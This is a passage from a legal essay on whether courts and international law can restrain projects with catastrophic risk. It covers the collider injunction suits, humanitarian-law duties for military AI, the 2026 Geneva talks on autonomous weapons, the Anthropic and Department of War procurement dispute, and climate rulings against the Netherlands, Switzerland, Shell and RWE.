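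A court could also use Johnson's method to stop almost any project, because every safety study is written by people with careers, relies on assumptions that might be wrong and has some chance of containing a mistake. Johnson himself warned that judges who always chose caution would become puppets of anyone able to make a complicated accusation. He proposed that judges be selective and give more weight to doubt where the theory is new and the experts all belong to one institution. That is sensible, but it does not tell a judge how much doubt is enough. The German requirement of a coherent account of the harm is a firmer test.

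The Oxford formula has the same weakness that Johnson found in Posner's sums. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. That probability could be small, since a flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not usually mean the bridge will fall. In the example above, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in a billion brings the total back to about one in a billion.

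His legal argument was also weak. In *Harris Stanley* everyone knew that landslides happen and that trains used the line, so the judges were not guessing about an unknown process. Johnson also relied on a flexible test for temporary injunctions, under which "serious questions" can be enough if the claimant has far more to lose than the defendant. But in a November 2008 case about navy sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court had held that a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. On its face, that rules out an injunction against a one-in-a-million catastrophe, however large.

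An injunction would also have held up research. The collider's physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, and a temporary order lasting until the end of a trial could easily have delayed that discovery by years. As nearly everyone expected, the collider has not destroyed the Earth. Johnson had pointed out in advance that a few years of safe operation would not prove the machine safe for ever. That is true, but those years are evidence against the fear that ordinary running would quickly end the world.

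### From a collider to an AI model

Several of the barriers in these cases would be lower in a suit against a frontier developer. The developer decides whether to release its model, so a claimant would not have to sue a minor funder, as Wagner did. A company has no treaty immunity like CERN's. The reasoning in *Greenham Women* concerned decisions about war and alliances, so it would mainly help a developer working for a government, not one making an ordinary commercial release.

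Proving a credible threat would remain hard. If a claimant fears that someone will use the model to make a weapon, the harm depends on strangers' choices, as it depended on Soviet choices in the missile cases. The claimant could answer Dickson's objection with concrete evidence, such as tests in which the model gave novices real help with a pathogen, or proof that an identified group was trying to use it. Loss of control is more like the black hole feared in the collider case, because the harm would be unprecedented and much of the argument about its likelihood is theoretical.

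Johnson listed artificial intelligence among the threats that might one day bring a case like this to court, and his method suits it fairly well. A judge can ask outside experts to test a model before its release, but can't ask them to run a small trial of a black hole. A court could also order developers to hand over internal assessments and messages, and judges ask Johnson's questions about haste and self-interest in ordinary fraud cases. However, developers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because there is no natural precedent for their models that could show they are safe.

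International law played almost no part in any of the collider cases, but it could have. Johnson imagined a world agency for accelerator safety whose standards had the force of law. If the collider had broken one of them, he wrote, an injunction would have been a "slam dunk". The judge would only have had to compare the machine with the standard, not estimate the chance that the Earth would disappear.

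## Humanitarian law and AI in war, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013 governments have been discussing whether to write a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. In November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate one. Armies that use AI therefore still work under humanitarian law written for older weapons. Its most relevant duties are to review new weapons, take precautions in attack, and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions.

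### Legal review before use

The duty to review new weapons applies earliest. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its defence department has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since 1974.

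A developer can train a general-purpose model without triggering Article 36, because no government has yet proposed to use it in war. The duty to conduct a legal review begins when a government considers the model for that use, and it falls on that government even if a private company did all the engineering. A government that buys a finished system must make its own legal assessment. It will usually need the seller's test results, but Article 36 does not oblige the seller to provide them, so the government has to require them in the contract.

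The protocol clearly requires a review for a drone that picks its own targets, but not for a program that drafts supply orders. The requirement is less clear for decision-support tools, which sort through intelligence and suggest targets to a person who decides whether to attack. Such a tool is probably part of a method of warfare, because it affects whom the army attacks, but the protocol does not define "method of warfare."

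Reviewers also have to keep up with new versions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update its model Claude like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The US defence department and cloud companies test each new version before the department uses it in operations. The tests the court described cover security and behaviour, but lawyers could review the model at the same point.

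Article 36 is weak mainly because states can keep their reviews secret. No international body checks the reviews, and only a small minority of governments have said they carry them out regularly. Someone who suspects that an army adopted a model without a review has little chance of finding out.

### Precautions in attack

The duty of precaution applies when someone uses the system. Article 57 of the protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so officers planning a strike for next week must check more than soldiers under fire do.

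In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

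If the report is accurate, the system wrongly marked about a hundred of every thousand people it named. Humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, but an officer who knew of errors on that scale and had time to look at the evidence would struggle to argue that a 20-second check was everything feasible.

The developer of such a tool influences these decisions, for example by choosing whether the screen shows the evidence behind a recommendation. But its staff do not plan or decide on the attack unless they help to select targets. If officers cannot tell why a tool recommends a target, Article 57 requires them to verify the target in some other way, but it does not require the developer to build a better tool.

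### The duty to ensure respect

In Article 1 of each Geneva Convention, states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect" for it in all circumstances. A government must therefore control its own forces and anyone else acting under its authority. States disagree about how far the duty extends to foreign armies. The ICRC holds that a state must not help others violate the conventions and must do what it reasonably can to stop them. The United States denies that states have a legal duty to stop others. The duty not to help has firmer support, because the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States must not encourage Nicaraguan rebels to break the conventions.

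This duty matters most when a developer sells to a foreign army. The ICRC reads it as requiring the developer's government to consider whether the sale would help that army violate the law, but the F-35 cases show how hard it is to make a court enforce such a duty. American judges would probably not enforce Article 1 because, like the treaty in *Medellín*, it uses the word "undertake".

All three duties fall mainly on the state or its commanders because they hold the intelligence, set the rules for opening fire and give the orders. This division of responsibility works less well for an AI model than for a rifle, because the buyer can see what a rifle does, but only the developer may know the model's weaknesses.

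### The Geneva talks

In April 2013 a coalition of campaign groups called for a ban on autonomous weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, agreed to discuss the subject. The convention looked suitable because its members had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they came into general use.

Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. At their Sixth Review Conference in 2021 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

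In September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the group of experts would agree on international rules. The group did adopt a report, but only after the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

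The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and began with a Russian objection to the agenda. A clear majority of the convention's 128 members supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, supported a one-year deadline. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, explains that the members decide by consensus, so any one could block the proposal.

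Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority gave ground:

| Stage of the conference | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" stand in brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives. |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. |
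| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions". |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. |

Russia reportedly objected to both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

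The talks will now continue until 2028, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any one of them can veto a later decision to make it a binding protocol.

Counts of the states that wanted a binding treaty differ slightly. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total midway through the conference. Swissinfo reported nearly 100, and the Guardian reported more than 100.

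Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the members now have to draft an instrument and not just its elements. They have made no progress on the instrument's legal force, which matters most to anyone hoping to rely on it in court.

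### Arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. A commander may activate one without knowing exactly what it will attack, or when. If it then kills civilians, prosecutors may find nobody who intended or foresaw the deaths. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricting the rest. Supporters also consider a treaty urgent because armies already use AI to find targets.

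The United States made the opposing case in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, arguing that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians, for example by guiding munitions more accurately or making them deactivate themselves. A broad ban could therefore lead to more deaths. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states have not agreed on a definition of the weapons. A treaty would also be hard to verify, since a software change could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

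The American argument about accuracy is a good reason to allow some autonomous weapons but not to refuse negotiations, because a treaty could permit accurate systems and still ban unpredictable ones. Verification is a more serious problem, although states have banned other weapons, including biological ones, without inspections.

Løvold thinks supporters will now have to work outside the convention. Governments have done this before, with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties avoided the veto, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

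A treaty on autonomous weapons could apply to private companies through the laws its members pass to implement it. The 1997 mine treaty, for example, requires its members to impose criminal penalties on people in their territory who develop or produce mines. An equivalent ban on autonomous weapons would affect companies that build them. It probably wouldn't cover developers of general-purpose models, or of decision-support tools that leave the attack to a human officer, unless the negotiators expressly included them.

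### Whether a supplier can answer for an unlawful attack

Complicity is easier to prove against a company that sells a decision-support tool to an army at war, because the company knows who its customer is. But a prosecutor would still have to show that someone in the army had committed a war crime.

Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker does it deliberately or, on some courts' reading, recklessly. If an AI tool misidentifies a school as a barracks and an officer honestly believes the result, the officer has probably committed no war crime, even if careless checking breached the duty of precaution. If there was no crime, the developer cannot be an accomplice to it. Developers are therefore least likely to be prosecuted for harm caused by their own products' mistakes, although that is the harm for which they are most responsible.

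If the attack was deliberate, the prosecutor must show that the tool had a substantial effect on it. That would be easy to prove for software that produced the target list and difficult for software that translated some documents months earlier.

Armies also use the same supplies for lawful and unlawful operations, and international judges have disagreed about when a supplier is guilty of aiding the unlawful ones. Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff in the 1990s, sent ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which massacred civilians. In February 2013 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him of aiding those crimes. They required proof that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes and not just towards the war effort. In January 2014 another panel of the tribunal's appeal judges held that customary law contains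 no such requirement.

The Perišić approach would protect nearly every company that supplies an army. Under the later approach, which a UN-backed court for Sierra Leone had also taken, the outcome would depend mainly on what the company knew. Under the International Criminal Court's purpose test, a developer interested only in payment could still escape conviction.

The strongest case would involve changes made for a particular customer. For example, after UN investigators report that an army has deliberately attacked hospitals, the army might ask the developer to stop its tool from flagging hospitals as protected. Engineers who understood the reason and made the change would be in much the same position as van Anraat, who kept supplying Iraq after it had used poison gas. It would be very hard to convict a developer that delivered a finished model and never learned how the army used it.

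Victims who sued in the United States would have no claim under the Alien Tort Statute and might face the government contractor defence.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 showed how a developer may try to limit military use of its AI through contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

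In autumn 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

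On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The department formally excluded Anthropic in early March under two procurement statutes, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

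On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the government had misused a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She set aside the designation under that statute but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

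The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the other statute on 25 September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. This law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three judges held that the person's motive is irrelevant.

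Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old version for ever. They also found that the department had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its political views.

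Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a litigation database, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the broader statute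 remains in place.

### Contract as the working limit

Neither court had to consider the laws of war, because the dispute concerned procurement statutes and the US Constitution. Anthropic's restrictions also went beyond existing law, which was one of the department's main complaints. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the department's policy permits them, though many need review by senior officials first. A contract for "all lawful uses" would therefore have allowed lethal autonomous warfare with any system that could comply with the general rules. If the United States had joined a treaty banning certain autonomous weapons, the same wording would have excluded them automatically.

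The contract had clear advantages over humanitarian law as a way to limit military use. It applied before any attack, and Anthropic could insist on it without a victim, a war crime or proof of anyone's intent. The company could also refuse to sign if the customer rejected its terms.

The contract was much weaker once the department had the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a breach. Civilians harmed by a breach would probably have had no right to enforce the contract, because they would not have been parties to it.

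A developer could also be penalized for asking how its AI is used. The department justified the exclusion partly by citing an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A developer that asks such questions is more likely to discover a crime and stop helping with it, but suppliers have a reason not to ask if customers treat the questions as disloyalty.

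Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army faces operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over the lawful uses of essential software. This is a serious objection to private limits if the supplier can withdraw the software during a battle or if officers have to ask it for permission. It is weaker against a fixed restriction that both sides can read before they sign.

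Competition limits what one developer's refusal can achieve. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Congress could prevent this by writing the restrictions into procurement law, which would bind the department whichever supplier it chose.

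## Climate rulings on the duty to prevent serious harm, 2015 to 2026

The duty of prevention and human rights treaties apply in peacetime, when humanitarian law rarely does. Since 2015, climate plaintiffs have used them to win the strongest precedents for claims about future harm. Like the opponents of missiles and the collider, they feared damage that lay largely decades ahead and depended on what many other people did. Judges still ordered the Dutch government to cut the country's emissions, and Shell was under a similar order for three years.

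### From a smelter to a pulp mill

The duty of prevention began as a rule between neighbouring states. In the Trail Smelter award of 1941, the arbitrators held that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury was clear and convincing. The injury at Trail could be proved because it had already happened.

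In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to a project whose effects were still in dispute. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and one of them built its mill. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to its neighbour's environment. A state fails to meet that duty if it allows a risky industrial project without first assessing its effects across the border.

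Uruguay broke a treaty by approving the mills before notifying Argentina and negotiating with it. But Argentina did not prove that the finished mill was polluting the river unlawfully, so the judges refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it.

### The Dutch government and the 25 per cent cut

In 2013 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands together with about 900 citizens. The government was working towards an EU target of cutting emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. Urgenda wanted a cut of at least 25 per cent. It took that figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In 2007 the IPCC had reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 to keep warming below two degrees.

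A district court in The Hague ordered the 25 per cent cut in 2015, relying mainly on Dutch tort law. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. The Supreme Court confirmed it on 20 December 2019. The judges reasoned in four steps:

1. The two articles oblige a state to act against a "real and immediate risk" to its residents, as ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda* notes. The duty applies even if the danger may never materialise, and it protects the whole population of a threatened area.
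2. Climate change is a global problem, but each country must still do its part.
3. The climate treaties and the scientific consensus put the Dutch part at 25 per cent or more.
4. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the convention, so the order did not intrude on politics. The government could choose how to make the cut.

The third step is the most open to criticism, because the IPCC's range applied to industrialised countries as a group and did not specify what any one of them had to do. The judges responded by expecting the government to justify doing less. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' own summary, *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%* (2019), the government never explained how it could make a smaller cut and still reach the final target it had accepted in time.

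The order changed Dutch policy. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, reports in its case summary *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* that the government closed a coal-fired power station in 2019 instead of 2024 and doubled its green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion. The country met the target in 2020, a year of pandemic lockdowns, but emissions then rose again and it missed the same target in later years.

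Dutch judges have continued to supervise climate policy. Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 the appeal court in The Hague told the government to press on with binding national targets in line with the Paris Agreement.

### KlimaSeniorinnen and the test for victims

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view of the convention on 9 April 2024. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves endangered its members' health. Four women also brought claims in their own names.

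The four women lost because the judges did not accept them as victims. To qualify, an individual must meet two conditions:

- Climate change exposes her to adverse effects of high intensity, with severe consequences for her personally.
- She has a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The judges said this threshold was especially high. The women had described how they suffered in hot weather, but had not shown a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve.

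The association could sue even though its members might fail that test. It was lawfully established, existed to defend people against the effects of climate change, and could genuinely represent them. The judges did not want to let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, but they recognised that climate change affects people collectively and that those who will suffer most may be too young to take part in today's decisions.

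The European Court of Human Rights found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that a state must adopt, and apply in practice, rules capable of limiting climate change. A state has wide discretion in choosing its methods, but little over whether to pursue that aim. Switzerland had missed an earlier emissions target and had not worked out a national limit on its remaining emissions.

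Unlike the Dutch courts, the European Court of Human Rights did not order Switzerland to cut its emissions by a specific amount. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

### The World Court's climate opinion

In 2019 Pacific Island students began campaigning for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the law of the sea tribunal and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already given climate opinions.

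The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) states that the duty of prevention arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. To decide whether a risk is significant, a state must consider how likely the harm is together with how bad it would be. Relying partly on their 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the judges rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, such as fumes from a smelter.

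A state does not have to succeed in preventing the harm. It must use due diligence, which the judges said can require it to:

- pass laws that cover public and private operators, and enforce them
- actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk
- take account of international standards, including non-binding ones
- respond to plausible signs of danger without waiting for certainty
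- assess the risks of especially significant projects before they go ahead
- notify and consult other states where a planned activity puts them at risk.

The due diligence standard rises with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and with the state's wealth and expertise. For climate change the judges called it "stringent", because the IPCC's reports had established the danger beyond dispute. They used the precautionary principle as a guide to what due diligence requires, but did not declare it a separate rule of customary law.

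Several governments had objected that they were not responsible for the emissions of private companies. The judges rejected this objection because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction, whether or not those companies' emissions count as acts of the state. Licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be part of a breach.

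In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost to prevent serious climate harm, including harm from fossil fuel production. The opinion imposes no duty on the fossil fuel companies themselves.

### Breach and its consequences

A state that breaks these duties must still perform them. It must also stop the breach, which may mean revoking the laws or permits that caused it. It may have to promise not to repeat the breach. If the breach caused damage, the state owes reparation, such as rebuilding infrastructure or paying compensation.

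Reparation is the hardest of these to obtain. The injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The judges accepted that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but said a court could still establish it case by case. They noted that scientists can estimate each country's share of total emissions, and that a state can be responsible even when others contributed to the harm.

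A claimant who only wants a breach to stop does not have to prove that the breach caused harm. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", and gave failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess their effects as examples of wrongful acts. This helps claimants more than the court's 2007 ruling in Bosnia's genocide case. However, the court in 2025 was discussing damage that had already begun, so it did not have to decide whether a state can breach the substantive duty to prevent harm if the feared disaster never happens.

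Any state may complain about a breach of the duty to protect the climate, because the duty is owed to the whole international community. A state that has suffered no injury can demand an end to the breach but cannot claim compensation for itself. To sue, it also needs a court with jurisdiction, as the Marshall Islands found. Individuals can bring claims only under a treaty or other law that allows them to, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

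The General Assembly endorsed the opinion on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. China voted in favour, according to the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action*.

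The resolution calls on states to take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate. It also asks the UN Secretary-General to report on compliance in time for the session that opens in September 2027. Neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding, but national judges can cite the opinion as an authoritative account of duties that already bind states.

### How treaties entered Shell's duty of care

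The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie used the arguments from Urgenda against a company. Under the Dutch civil code, an act is unlawful if it violates a statute, infringes someone's rights, or breaks the unwritten rules of proper social conduct, and Milieudefensie relied on the last of these.

On 26 May 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it bought. It also covered emissions from suppliers and from customers who burned Shell's fuels, but for these Shell only had to make its best efforts. Milieudefensie later put emissions from Shell's own operations and purchased energy at 5 per cent of the total.

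Shell appealed, and on 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions. The judges first found that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, citing Urgenda, KlimaSeniorinnen and rulings from Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil and India. Human rights treaties mainly bind governments, but Dutch judges may use the values behind them to interpret open-ended rules between private parties, which Dutch lawyers call indirect horizontal effect.

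The judges then turned to soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, a business should look for harm to human rights that it contributes to and act to prevent or reduce it. Shell had publicly endorsed both. The judges considered these standards alongside the seriousness of the danger and Shell's contribution to it and ability to help. They expected more of Shell than of most companies because it had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a hundred years.

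Shell also argued that only legislators could balance climate policy against the cost and security of energy. The judges answered that neither the EU nor the Dutch parliament had said that complying with existing climate laws was enough. A company could therefore owe more than the statutes required, although judges had to consider those statutes when deciding how much more.

### Why the appeal judges dropped the figure

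Milieudefensie's claim failed over the size of the emissions cut it demanded. Shell already planned a larger cut in emissions from its own operations and purchased energy, and had achieved much of it by the end of 2023, so the judges saw no threatened breach to prevent.

Ruling on the emissions of Shell's customers was more difficult. The judges accepted a broad scientific consensus that the world had to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, but that figure was an average across all countries and industries. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning another company's coal, Shell's total would rise even though the world's emissions might fall.

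The judges next looked for a reduction figure specific to oil and gas, but found that experts disagreed too much. Even in Milieudefensie's own comparison, estimates of the necessary cut ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 per cent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 per cent for gas. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, had also changed its projections between 2021 and 2023. The judges declined to base a fixed legal limit for one company on changing projections.

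They also doubted that an order would help the climate. Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and competitors could take over that trade. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, similarly said that a ruling would not reduce customers' demand for petrol, diesel and gas (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The result is hard to reconcile with Urgenda, in which the Supreme Court took the bottom of a range for a group of countries and imposed it on one of them as a minimum. Milieudefensie had asked for 25 per cent as a last resort, which was below every estimate in its own comparison. But Shell disputed those estimates, and the International Energy Agency's 2023 projection for gas was only 23 per cent. The Dutch government had also accepted climate treaties that addressed industrialised countries and had set its own targets. No comparable agreement divides the necessary cuts among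 companies.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) says it argued there that the law does provide a basis for imposing a specific percentage. The judges will review the appeal court's reasoning and its application of the law, but not consider new facts. Their decision is expected between April and September 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

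In 2024 the appeal judges said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but they did not decide the point because Milieudefensie had asked only for a percentage cut in emissions. NL Times' *New lawsuit against Shell* (2026) reported that the group sued Shell again in April 2026, over its plans to expand gas production.

On 25 June 2026, a Paris court also ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must take account of what its customers emit when they burn its oil and gas, according to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*.

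### A house in Peru and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, a city below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE in Essen, where it is based. He asked RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, a percentage that matched its estimated share of global industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

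Lliuya relied on a provision of the German civil code that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property. The Essen court dismissed the claim, but the appeal court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence. In 2022 its judges and experts travelled to Peru to inspect the lake and the house.

On 28 May 2025 the judges in Hamm accepted the principle behind Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against RWE. They held that a large emitter whose emissions threaten someone's property can have a duty to prevent the damage. If it refuses, a court can hold it liable for a share of the cost before any damage occurs. The judges rejected RWE's defences that Peru was too far from Germany and that the company's power stations had government permits.

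Lliuya still lost because the danger to his own house was too small. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1 per cent, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to do serious damage. The judges did not allow a further appeal.

The case concerned one house, so it does not settle whether a 1 per cent chance of a much greater loss would be enough. The World Court's approach suggests it could be, because a state must weigh severity as well as likelihood. But that approach governs states, and in the collider case Germany's constitutional court had refused to lower its requirements merely because the feared disaster was so large.

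### What the climate claimants could rely on

The successful claims depended on three things that the collider's opponents lacked. Judges could rely on the IPCC's summary of the science, which the Dutch government could hardly dispute in court because governments had approved its main conclusions line by line. Emissions are measurable, so judges could compare a country's record with a target. States had also ratified climate treaties with a stated goal and human rights treaties that some national courts could enforce.

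AI is beginning to get scientific assessments like those on climate change. An international group of experts published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The report and the panel's work can help a claimant show that a danger is plausible. But researchers disagree far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than climate scientists do about the effects of carbon dioxide, so a judge would have less reason to treat the risk as established.

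Developers can measure how much computing power they used to train a model and how well it performs on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a judge cannot determine from either measurement how much harm the model will cause. Governments have also not agreed on a level of risk that developers must stay below. In the Shell climate case, the judges refused to set a percentage by which the company had to cut its emissions, even though experts had offered several.

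The right to life applies to AI as it does to floods and heatwaves, at least in countries whose courts enforce it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights requires its members to address risks from private companies, but it leaves them considerable freedom over how to do so and sets no limit comparable to the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

A claimant who cannot point to an agreed limit on risk could instead ask for a proper risk assessment. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the government's approvals of production at three oilfields in a case about what an environmental assessment must cover. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, finds both advances and setbacks in the court's treatment of those requirements. The court did not have to calculate how much oil Norway could safely produce. It could intervene because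 the companies needed government approval, which frontier developers generally do not need before deploying a model.

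## The argument that states must already regulate frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

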